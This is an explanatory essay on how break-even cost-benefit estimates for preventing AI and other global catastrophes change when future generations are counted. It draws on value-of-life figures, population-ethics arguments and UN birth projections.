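# Counting the next few generations in break-even estimates for AI catastrophe

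## How a break-even probability is calculated for people alive today

A break-even estimate is a calculation of how likely a disaster must be, or how much a programme must lower its probability, for the programme to be worth its cost. Economists use these estimates when they know roughly what a precaution costs and what the disaster would destroy, but have no reliable figure for the disaster's probability. AI catastrophe is one such case. It has never happened, so economists can't estimate its probability from past records, and forecasts for the coming decades range from under 1% to more than 10%.

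The break-even probability depends on whom the estimate counts. Most estimates count either the people alive today or the whole human future, which could include vastly more people than have ever lived. A less common choice is to count people alive today plus everyone born within the next 50 to 200 years. This estimate builds on the one for people alive today, so the calculation for living people comes first.

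### Expected loss and the value of a statistical life

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 10 deaths. A safety measure that lowers the chance to 0.6% saves 4 lives in expectation. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes. In almost every case, the measure changes nothing because the accident would not have happened anyway.

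To weigh those 4 lives against a budget, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death prevented. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life, not a sum anyone has agreed to die for. Economists estimate the real figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing what they do, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work or how much they spend on smoke detectors.

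The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Any break-even estimate that uses this range will also vary threefold. Agencies sometimes assign no dollar value to a health effect, which then adds nothing to the benefit side, however many people it affects. EPA, for example, announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting dollar values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because it considered the values too uncertain, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory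 Benefits* (2026).

### The two thresholds

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis takes the cost, the lives at stake, the value per life and the fall in risk, and works out whether the programme pays. Break-even analysis leaves the fall in risk blank and solves for it:

break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (people × value per life)

Here "people" means those who would die in the catastrophe. Suppose a $1 billion programme guards against an event that would kill a million people, each valued at $10 million. The event would destroy $10 trillion of value, and the programme costs 0.01% of that, so it pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the event by at least 0.01 percentage points. This threshold does not depend on the starting probability, so a fall from 5% to 4.99% is worth as much as a fall from 0.02% to 0.01%.

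Often, though, people want to know how likely the catastrophe must be before anyone should bother. That needs one more number, the share of the risk that the programme removes:

break-even probability = break-even risk reduction ÷ share of the risk removed

The break-even probability is 0.1% if the same programme removes a tenth of the risk, and 1% if it removes a hundredth. Even if a programme needs only a tiny risk reduction to break even, the catastrophe must therefore be fairly likely if the programme removes just a small fraction of the risk.

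A "1% reduction" can mean a cut of one percentage point or a cut of one per cent of the risk. If the risk starts at 5%, the first leaves 4% and the second leaves 4.95%, so the first cut is twenty times as large.

### A US programme against three catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley provide numbers for a real case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They chose this approach partly because they doubt that voters would accept heavy sacrifices for the far future.

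They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that a ten-year US programme to prevent such catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

World population should stay below 9 billion over the period, so if everyone runs the same risk, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. A 0.1-point fall in the probability of the catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.

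Government analysts give a benefit less value the later it arrives. Shulman and Thornley use the highest standard discount rate, 7% a year, and assume that the government pays the whole cost on the first day and gets the whole benefit at the end of year ten. Discounting at 7% for ten years divides the benefit by about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion. This is more than the programme's $400 billion cost, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test.

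The chapter's figures also give the break-even point, though the chapter doesn't calculate it. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a cut worth the programme's $400 billion cost is 400/646 of 0.1, or about 0.062 points. The formula gives the same answer. The catastrophe would kill about 181.5 million Americans, each life is valued at about $3.56 million after discounting, and $400 billion is 0.062% of the product. The programme would still pay for itself if it reduced the risk by nearly 40% less than estimated.

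The break-even calculation can start from the chapter's own estimate of the danger, which combines the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics) into a 17% risk, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Cutting the risk per decade by 0.1 percentage points removes roughly one-eighteenth of it. A programme that removes that share breaks even when the risk for the decade is about 1.15%.

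The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, and Shulman and Thornley present it as one. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we are unsure of, and they claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is the better estimate, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. Neither figure is based on an experiment or historical record. This is the weakest part of the calculation, and the break-even form helps most here because a sceptic can ignore the 0.1 and ask only whether the programme would reduce the risk by at least 0.062 points.

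The value per life is more reliable, at least for a programme of this size. A fall of 0.055 percentage points is about 1 in 1,800 over ten years. That is within the range of risks the values are meant for, since EPA describes its regulations as cutting individual risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The formula works for small changes in risk but should not be given much weight for large ones. If a programme lowered everyone's risk of death by 20 percentage points, the same $7 million would imply that each person would pay $1.4 million for it, which is more than most people have. According to *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, studies typically find a value of a statistical life of 3 to 10 times average lifetime income, so someone with an average income could not pay that sum even to escape certain death.

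### The part that concerns AI

The items that Shulman and Thornley list for this programme add up to $319.6 billion, which they round up generously to $400 billion. About $300 billion pays for pandemic defences, including a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for dangerous organisms. At most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, though AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures.

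A verdict on the bundle is weak evidence about AI work in particular, since the bundle could pass because of its AI component or despite it. Conversely, Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

The break-even formula requires only a cost and a death toll, so it can be applied to AI risk separately. With the chapter's values, spending $10 billion breaks even if it reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. The formula doesn't show whether $10 billion would reduce the risk that much, and the chapter gives no estimate for AI alone.

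*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies the same method to forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting these risks. The tournament used a lower threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave AI a 0.73% chance of causing one by 2050, and its domain experts gave 5%. Using the superforecasters' estimate, a value of $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, removing one per cent of the AI risk is worth $8.4 billion to the United States.

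A $10 billion programme would then have to remove about 1.2% of the risk, or about 0.009 percentage points. That is about six times the 0.0015 above, mostly because the death toll is so much smaller. If the risk is instead the experts' 5% and the toll stays the same, the programme must still remove 0.009 points, but that is now less than 0.2% of the risk. People whose risk estimates differ sevenfold can therefore agree on the break-even risk reduction in points, and disagree only about what share of the risk it represents.

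### Leaving out children not yet born

The $646 billion figure includes children born after 2025, because a catastrophe in 2035 would kill them too. To count only people alive today, Shulman and Thornley switch from lives to life-years. They multiply the projected US population in each age group by the years its members could still expect to live, and find that about 80% of the life-years saved in 2035 would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Eighty per cent of $646 billion is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

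The break-even risk reduction therefore rises to 400/517 of 0.1, or about 0.077 points, and the margin for error in the 0.1-point judgment shrinks from nearly 40% to just over 20%. The 0.077-point figure counts only people alive today and is the programme's present-generation baseline.

The 80% is slightly odd because it gives young children extra weight for the years they have ahead of them, whereas the value of a statistical life is the same at every age. EPA applies that value regardless of age, and the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* notes that Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, tells agencies not to vary it by age. In a projection for 2033, children under ten make up about 12% of Americans but have about 21% of the remaining life-years. Splitting the benefit by number of people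 instead would give the living about 88% of it and put the threshold near 0.070 points. Circular A-4 also recommends that agencies consider reporting values by life-year, so either method is defensible, and the choice matters much less than the guess about effectiveness.

Other choices affect the result more. Shulman and Thornley also try the Department of Transportation's main value for 2021, $11.8 million, with a 3% discount rate. At the other extreme, they value a quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted by health) at $100,000, which is roughly a long-standing American benchmark for medical spending, updated for inflation and growth. The table gives the break-even cut for each choice under the $400 billion programme, and the last column applies the 80% share.

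| Value and yearly discount rate | Everyone in the US at the end of the decade | Only Americans alive at the start |
|---|---|---|
| $11.8 million per life, 3% | 0.025 points | 0.031 points |
| $7 million per life, 7% | 0.062 points | 0.077 points |
| $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, 7% | 0.097 points | 0.12 points |

In the bottom row, counting the children born during the decade is enough to change the result. With them, a 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, and the programme just passes. Without them, the benefit is about $330 billion, and the programme fails. The row is a severe test, since Kearsley puts a quality-adjusted life-year at $726,000 for HHS even at the 3% rate.

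### The stakes multiplier

Adding people to the calculation changes one thing in the formula, the value at stake. Call the ratio m, the stakes multiplier:

m = value of everyone counted ÷ value of the people alive today

Suppose the people alive today are worth B dollars in total and the programme costs C dollars. If only they count, m is 1 and the baseline threshold is C ÷ B. Counting additional people raises the value at stake to m × B, so the threshold falls to C ÷ (m × B), which is the baseline divided by m. The break-even probability also falls by a factor of m, because the share of the risk that the programme removes does not change.

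In the US programme, for example, counting the children born over the decade raises the benefit from $517 billion to $646 billion, so m is 1.25 and the baseline falls from 0.077 points to 0.062. An m of 2 would lower it to 0.039 points and an m of 5 to about 0.015. The baseline and m have to describe the same population, so an m worked out from births worldwide should not be combined with a baseline that counts only Americans, whose birth rate is different.

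The division holds only while cost and effectiveness stay fixed. It shows that a particular programme can achieve less and still be worth its cost, but not how much further a government should increase its budget, which Charles Jones's spending model is designed to estimate. Shulman and Thornley expect extra spending to bring steeply diminishing returns, and they illustrate one reason with made-up numbers. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak permanently destroys humanity's prospects, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is added second removes only a quarter of a point. If both cost the same, the second needs an m of 2 to be as cost-effective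 as the first was when only people alive today were counted.

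## Who is added: people the catastrophe would kill and people who would never be born

A stakes multiplier above 1 means that an estimate counts people who are not yet alive, so it needs a rule for which ones to include. Some rules go by kinship, such as counting people's children and grandchildren. Others go by date of birth, such as counting everyone born over the next 50, 100 or 200 years. The two kinds of rule are nearly interchangeable in conversation but not in a calculation. Birth dates also show whether the catastrophe would kill someone or prevent them from being born.

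### Grandchildren and birth dates

A girl born today may have children until she is about 45, so her last child could be born in year 45. If that child also has a last baby at 45, the girl's youngest grandchild will be born in year 90. Men can father children later than this, but few do. Nobody alive is younger than today's newborns, so these dates are rough upper limits for everyone. A 50-year horizon therefore covers almost all the children of people now alive and many of their grandchildren, and a 100-year horizon covers nearly all the grandchildren. If parents are 30 on average when a child is born, a 200-year horizon reaches the sixth generation descended from today's newborns.

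Within those limits, a rule that adds only the children of people alive today would give odd results. For example, two babies might be born on the same day in year 20, one to a mother who is 15 today and the other to 18-year-old parents who have not been born yet. The rule would add the first baby but not the second, though both would be the same age when a catastrophe came.

A bigger problem is that many of the relatives are already alive. A woman of 70 might have two children in their forties and three grandchildren at school. All six are among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today. An estimate that starts from those 8.3 billion and then adds her children and grandchildren counts this family of six as eleven people. It should add only relatives who have not yet been born, which for most people over 50 means some grandchildren and hardly any children.

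Descriptions of the published estimates make it easy to count living people twice. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adds a group of future people equal in number to the current population. He defines the group by its size, not by descent, so he counts nobody twice. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, published in an investor's newsletter, describes the same group as "our children and grandchildren". A reader who took that phrase literally and looked up how many children and grandchildren living people have would get a figure that includes many people already in the baseline. Counting only births from today onward avoids this problem.

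### An extinction in year ten

Suppose humanity dies out ten years from now. About 130 million people are born each year, so about 1.3 billion will be born before then, and the catastrophe would kill them at age ten or younger. The people who would have been born later would never exist.

Some people alive today will die of other causes before the catastrophe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 620 million over ten years. Shulman and Thornley make the same kind of deduction for the United States, where they expect 6.45% of the people alive in 2025 to die of something else within the decade. If nearly all of the 620 million are people alive now, the catastrophe would kill about 7.7 billion of today's population and 1.3 billion children born in the meantime. That is about 9 billion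 people, one in seven of whom is not yet born.

If we count each person once and add only those the catastrophe would kill, m is 9 ÷ 7.7, or about 1.17. Leaving out ordinary deaths changes this only slightly, to 1.16. The American figure of 1.25 is higher because it is based on life-years, and children have more of those left to lose.

A 50-year horizon adds another forty years of births. At the present rate that is 5.2 billion people, none of whom would be born if the catastrophe happened. Including them raises m to 14.2 ÷ 7.7, or about 1.84. Only a fifth of the 6.5 billion people this horizon adds in total would die in the catastrophe. With a 100-year horizon the share is about a tenth, or slightly more if births decline.

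The split depends heavily on when the catastrophe comes. An extinction in year 30 would kill about 3.9 billion of the same 6.5 billion. One in year three would kill fewer than 400 million, and m would be only about 1.05 if the never-born were left out. For people who expect an AI catastrophe very soon, counting the children it would kill therefore barely lowers the threshold. To get a threshold much lower than the present-generation baseline, they have to count it as a loss when someone who would have had a good life is never born.

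### Whether never being born is a loss

Shulman and Thornley observe that many people reject this premise, at least in its strong form, which holds that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. A government that counts the next 50 years of births can rely on a much weaker version, but it still needs some version to justify counting four-fifths of the people it adds.

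On the total view, an outcome is better, other things equal, if it contains more wellbeing, whether that wellbeing goes to people who would exist anyway or to additional people. Extinction therefore destroys the value of the 5.2 billion lives as well as the remaining years of the 9 billion, and m is 1.84.

The philosopher John Broome gives a good argument for assigning some value to additional lives. He rejects the idea that adding a person with a decent life leaves the world exactly as good as before. He compares three worlds, one without a certain child, one in which she has a fairly good life, and one in which she has a very good life. If adding her were neutral in both cases, all three worlds would be equally good. But the third world is better than the second, because it is better for her and nobody else is affected. So adding her can't be exactly neutral in both cases.

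Broome's argument defeats one version of neutrality, but not all of them. Melinda Roberts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, rejects the exact-neutrality version as a failure and uses a more cautious one: an outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for at least one person who does or will exist in it. Broome's argument does not apply to this version, because it gives a condition for calling an outcome worse but does not settle whether two outcomes are equally good.

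Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, offers a different kind of support in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value, and points out that citizens talk about being good ancestors, parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren, and human progress depends on there being humans. These attitudes are weak evidence for the total view. Someone who wants to be a good ancestor may simply want whoever comes later to live well. And if people mourn extinction as the end of a shared project, the loss does not double when the number of missing people doubles. That would justify adding something for extinction, but not multiplying by the number of missing people.

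The standard objection to the total view is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Imagine two possible outcomes. In one, there is a large population whose lives are all very good. In the other, there are the same people and many more, but every life is barely worth living. If the second population is big enough, it contains more wellbeing in total, so it is the better outcome on the total view. Most philosophers find this hard to accept. Defenders of the total view reply that the conclusion is less repugnant than it looks, or that almost every credible theory leads to some form of it.

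This objection is not very relevant to a horizon of 50 to 200 years. The added people would live roughly as we do, in roughly our numbers, and no one is asking the present population to reduce its quality of life to a bare minimum for their sake. Contraception raises a more pressing difficulty. If couples chose smaller families and births halved between years 10 and 50, 2.6 billion people would never exist. On the total view, that loss is half as great as the loss of all the births that extinction would prevent over the same years, before counting what the couples gain. Few governments treat falling birth rates as a calamity on that scale. Someone who uses an m of 1.84 should either accept the comparison or explain why a missing birth matters more when extinction is the cause.

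Critical-level utilitarianism keeps most of the total view and softens the repugnant conclusion. It counts an additional life as a gain only to the extent that the life's wellbeing exceeds a set level. If that level were a fifth of the wellbeing in an ordinary life, each of the 5.2 billion never-born would count for four-fifths of a life, while the 1.3 billion children whom the catastrophe kills would count in full because they exist either way. The multiplier would be about 1.7. The view also leads to another awkward result, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. Adding a life that is worth living but below the critical level makes the world worse, so in some cases it would be better to create a few people with bad lives than many people with mildly good ones.

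### The case for counting only those who will exist

The person-affecting view starts from the idea, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". A ten-year-old who dies in the catastrophe loses the rest of her life, but a person who is never conceived loses nothing, because there is no one to bear the loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the idea by saying that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The argument is strong because it fits how most of us think about families. A couple who decide against a third child have not wronged anyone, however happy the child would have been.

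Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically imply that, other things equal, no one is ever required to make extra people more likely to exist. Preventing extinction has this effect after year ten. So on these views the 5.2 billion are not counted, and m stays at 1.17 whether the horizon is 50, 100 or 200 years, because a longer horizon adds only people who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

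Bostrom's version is narrower still. He adopts a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people, and contrasts it with an impersonal one that includes all possible future generations. His limit excludes even children born between now and the catastrophe, so m is 1. This simplification is useful for asking when people alive today should want superintelligence, but it is a poor fit for a public programme. A government that knows children will be alive in year ten has no obvious reason to leave their deaths out of its estimate just because they haven't been conceived yet.

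Thornley has also argued that person-affecting views fail. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), he describes a choice between creating Amy with a wellbeing of 1, creating Bobby with a wellbeing of 100, and creating both with a wellbeing of 10 each. It seems clear that one should create Bobby alone. But on a narrow person-affecting view, if the only options are Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, either is permissible, since Amy's life is worth living and Bobby loses nothing if he is never created. So if creating Amy alone is wrong when all three options are available, adding the option of creating both must have made it wrong, which is strange because creating both is itself wrong. A person-affecting view could avoid this result by permitting the creation of Amy alone at 1 or of both at 10, even when all three options are available, but Thornley finds these implausible too.

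Wide person-affecting views avoid this by requiring us to create the better-off child when one child would be born instead of the other. Thornley objects with a case where we decide about Amy and Bobby one after the other. Creating Amy and not creating Bobby are each permissible on their own, but together they produce the result that a wide view forbids in a single choice. Defenders must either let the verdict depend on how the choice is divided or say that the first decision makes the second one wrong.

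The dilemma is a serious problem for person-affecting views, but it counts less against using an m of 1.17 than it might seem. It concerns choices about which of several people to create, whereas after extinction no one is created at all. The view's judgement that failing to create anyone wrongs nobody is the part these cases test least.

### Happy and miserable lives

Most people who are neutral about creating happy people oppose creating miserable ones. The procreation asymmetry is the view that there is strong reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one just because the life would be good. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines a happy person as someone whose life is worth living and a miserable person as someone whose life is not.

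A simple defence is that a child born to a life of unrelieved suffering has a complaint against whoever chose to create her, while a child who would have been happy but was never conceived has none. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, develops a related view, on which the reasons for or against an act depend wholly on what could be said about it from the points of view of particular individuals.

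The best-known defence is Johann Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Frick argues that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence, and compares them to reasons to keep promises. You have reason to keep a promise you make, but no reason to make promises just so that there will be more kept promises. Likewise, if a person is going to exist, we have reason to give them a good life, but this gives us no reason to create people for the sake of their good lives. Creating a miserable person is like making a promise you know you will break. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think this account more plausible than earlier ones.

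*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick uses one term for two different distinctions when he separates reasons that concern states of the world from reasons that concern the people in it. The analogy with promises feels right because someone who never makes a promise gives up nothing of value, but whether the same is true of someone who never creates a happy person is the point in dispute. Roberts reports a further worry, that it is hard to explain how a miserable existence can make the world worse unless a happy one makes it better.

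Preventing extinction allows 5.2 billion more births by year 50, and some of those people will have lives not worth living. Under the asymmetry, miserable lives subtract value and happy ones add none, so every year added to the horizon past year ten lowers m. Suppose one in ten of the never-born would have been miserable, and each such life is as bad as an ordinary life is good. With a 50-year horizon, m falls from 1.17 to about 1.10. If the share were one in four, the subtraction would cancel the value added by counting the 1.3 billion children whom the catastrophe kills, and m would return to 1. With a 200-year horizon and a constant birth rate, even one in ten would lower m to about 0.85, and the threshold would be above the present-generation baseline.

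No one knows the true share, and many who accept the asymmetry would let a population's good lives offset its bad ones, so that the never-born count as neither a gain nor a loss. But the strict version shows that a longer horizon lowers the threshold only if additional good lives count as a gain.

### When people survive the catastrophe

The catastrophe considered so far is extinction, but Bostrom's older definition of an existential catastrophe, quoted in Thorstad's (2023) *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also covers "the permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. For example, an AI system, or a small group that controls one, might take power permanently while people go on living and having children. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that AI causes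 either human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Multiplying that 5% by 9 billion deaths treats every kind of disempowerment as if it killed everyone.

Thorstad models only extinction. He explains that the estimates he examines do the same, that including other catastrophes would complicate the model, and that on many views the future after such a catastrophe may have little value anyway. The last reason makes sense if a ruined future is compared with millions of years of flourishing. It is less convincing over 50 years, because the lives of billions of people at, say, half their expected wellbeing would still have a great deal of value.

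A collapse that leaves survivors falls in between. Shulman and Thornley's global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, which in a world of 9 billion could leave 4 billion alive to have children. If it killed five-ninths of every age group and births fell by the same fraction, the losses among the living, the recently born and the never-born would all shrink in the same proportion, and m on the total view would still be 1.84. If the survivors had larger families and births soon recovered, few births would be lost, and m would move towards 1.17. The survivors' children might also live much worse lives, a loss that a count of missing births leaves out.

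At first, it seems that a person-affecting view should count the later generations if the catastrophe is permanent disempowerment. Suppose disempowerment begins in year ten, births continue as before, and everyone from then on has half the wellbeing they would have had. The people born in years 10 to 50 exist, and their lives are worse than the lives people would have had otherwise, so it seems natural to add all 5.2 billion of them.

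### Different people in different futures

The people born after an AI takeover would not be the same people who would have been born without it. Who a person is depends on which egg and sperm met, and a split-second delay can change that. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if no one had ever invented railways and motor cars. A takeover would change where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so soon almost no conception would happen as it would have otherwise. A woman born in year 30 under the takeover would never have existed without it, so if her life is worth living, the takeover hasn't made her worse off. Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem.

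Parfit's own example is a community that chooses to use up its natural resources. The choice makes life slightly better for everyone over the next two centuries and much worse after that. Because it also changes who is born, it is worse for none of the people who live later, and yet the fall in their quality of life must surely count against it. (The example is also awkward for a 200-year horizon, which would take in only the people who gain.)

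When parents say that a takeover would be bad for "our grandchildren", the phrase hides the non-identity problem, because it refers to different people depending on whether the takeover happens. The same is true of "the generation born in 2060". Some philosophers have tried to solve the problem by saying that an act can be bad for "the couple's child", whoever that turns out to be. Parfit replied that even if a different child would have had a better life, no familiar moral principle implies that the actual child was wronged, since that child could not have had a better life.

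On a strict person-affecting view, disempowerment in year ten is worse only for people conceived before it. They are nearly the same people extinction would have killed, so m is again about 1.17. The philosopher David Boonin defends this position, holding that choices of this kind are not wrong when the people they create have lives worth living. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, replies that Boonin's argument would also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living in place of someone whose life is. That would remove the half of the asymmetry that almost everyone wants to keep, and with it any objection on behalf of people born into a takeover so bad that their lives were not worth living.

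The problem also affects the 1.3 billion children born before the catastrophe. A ten-year safety programme changes people's jobs and daily routines from its first weeks, so as the decade goes on, more and more of the children born are different people from those who would have been born without it. A five-year-old who dies because there was no programme might never have existed if there had been one. Roberts's preferred formulation deals with this by comparing each person's life with any future that was practically open to us, including one in which the same child is born and the catastrophe never happens. By that test the child does lose most of her life, so the figure of 1.17 still holds.

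Roberts applies similar reasoning to people born after a harmful choice. Just before the choice, any particular person has only a tiny chance of ever existing, and choosing well does not noticeably reduce it. If the person did exist, their life would be better under the better choice, so that choice has a higher expected value for them. Roberts concludes that the harmful choice can therefore be worse for the people born after it. However, because the loss is multiplied by such a small chance of existing, the expected loss may be too small to explain why the choice seems so wrong.

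Other philosophers match people across futures even when they are not the same people. On one proposal, we should create a better-off person instead of a worse-off one whenever the swap is one for one. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham develops a person-affecting view in which people in one outcome can have counterparts among the different people in another. If all 5.2 billion people born under disempowerment have counterparts in the better future, they count because they are worse off than those counterparts. Under extinction, there is no one after year ten to match with people in the better future.

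The table shows m for a catastrophe in year ten and a 50-year horizon, assuming that disempowerment doesn't change the number of births, reduces everyone's wellbeing by the same proportion, and leaves lives worth living.

| Who counts | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 1 | 1 |
| People conceived before the catastrophe | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Also later people who have a match in the other future | 1.17 | 1.84 |
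| Everyone due by year 50, as on the total view | 1.84 | 1.84 |

Disempowerment is still less bad than extinction after these multipliers are applied. If disempowerment takes half of everyone's wellbeing, the value at stake for people alive today is half as large as in extinction, so the baseline threshold, before dividing by m, is twice as high. On the total view, the break-even risk reduction for preventing disempowerment is then twice that for preventing extinction. If later people count only when they have a match, the ratio falls to about 1.3, because disempowerment's higher multiplier makes up for part of the smaller loss per person.

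## How many people will be born in the next 50, 100 and 200 years

So far we have calculated the number of added people by assuming a constant 130 million births a year, which gives 6.5 billion over 50 years. That total is about right, but the assumption becomes less reliable over longer periods because small differences in how many children people have compound with each generation. Over 200 years, fairly ordinary assumptions give totals from 11 billion to 23 billion.

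### How a projection produces births

Demographers project births with the cohort-component method. They start with the number of men and women of each age and move everyone forward one or five years at a time. At each step they subtract deaths, using a death rate for each age, and add births by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age. A projection for a single country must also account for migration, which cancels out for the world as a whole.

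Suppose a country has 1 million women in their late twenties and 120 in every 1,000 of them give birth each year. Over five years they have 600,000 babies, of whom about 293,000 are girls, since slightly more boys than girls are born. Twenty-five years later, the surviving girls are in their late twenties. If they have children at the same rate, they will have fewer than 180,000 babies over five years. The number of births in one generation limits the number in the next, regardless of what people decide about family size.

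The total fertility rate, the usual summary of birth rates, is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts this rate at 2.3 and the number of women aged 15 to 49 at nearly 2 billion. Those ages span 35 years, so yearly births should be about 2 billion × 2.3 ÷ 35, or 131 million. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) gives recorded figures of 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025.

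By the same arithmetic, births barely change for decades even though fertility is falling, an effect demographers call momentum. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to reach about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, because so many girls are already alive. If fertility has dropped to 2.1 births per woman by then, the two changes cancel and births are still about 132 million a year.

The UN's statisticians generate a large set of possible paths for each country's fertility and life expectancy, turn each path into birth and death rates by age, and run the cohort-component calculation on every one (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015, *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*). The medium projection runs roughly through the middle of the results.

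### Births to 2100

The UN usually revises its population projections every two years, but in September 2026 it still listed the 2024 revision as its flagship report. In the medium projection, world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Ritchie and Mathieu report that yearly births stay near 135 million for the next two decades and decline slowly in the second half of the century.

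If births hold at 135 million a year until 2050 and then fall evenly to about 110 million in 2100, 6.6 billion people will be born in the next 50 years and 9.4 billion by the end of the century. This path is close to the UN's medium projection. If the decline continues for another 26 years, the 100-year total is about 12 billion.

Counting future people means adding up births, because population growth is births minus deaths. In this projection, 9.4 billion people are born between now and 2100, but the population grows by only 1.9 billion because 7.5 billion people die, including most of those alive now. (That is about 100 million deaths a year, a plausible average given that annual deaths start at 63 million and are well above 100 million by 2100.) The total population in 2100 would also be the wrong count, because it includes some people who are alive today and leaves out everyone who was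 born and died in between.

Population size also depends on how long people live. A steady population of 10 billion needs 125 million births a year if people live to 80 on average, but only 100 million if they live to 100. Over a century, the difference adds up to 2.5 billion births, even though the population is the same size.

Besides the medium projection, the UN publishes a low and a high variant, in which women eventually have half a child fewer or half a child more. Half a child sounds small. In the low variant it removes a bit under a quarter of births for the first generation, since the mothers are the same women. From the 2050s onward many of those mothers are missing as well, and births fall to a little under 60% of the medium path by the 2070s and just over 40% by 2100. Applied generation by generation, the half-child difference gives the following rough totals:

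| UN variant | Born in the next 50 years | Born in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.7 billion | 7.1 billion |
| Medium | 6.6 billion | 12 billion |
| High | 8.7 billion | 19 billion |

At 50 years the high total is not quite double the low one. At 100 years it is nearly triple.

The three variants are not equally likely, and the UN has recently been lowering its projections. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN's 2019 revision projected a population of 10.9 billion in 2100, still growing. The 2022 revision projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 revision projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. A decade ago the UN put the chance that population would peak this century at about 30%, and it now puts it at 80%. The next revision may not be lower again, but anyone choosing between the high and low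 variants as a check on the medium should probably take the low one more seriously.

### The earlier peak

The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, the level at which each generation is as large as the last. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports their forecast that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion people lower than the UN's peak.

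The two sides' estimates of current fertility are close. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's replacement rate closer to 2.2 children per woman than the usual 2.1, which applies to rich countries where nearly all girls survive to adulthood. The UN's estimate of current fertility is only slightly above 2.2, and in its medium projection the world falls below replacement in about two decades.

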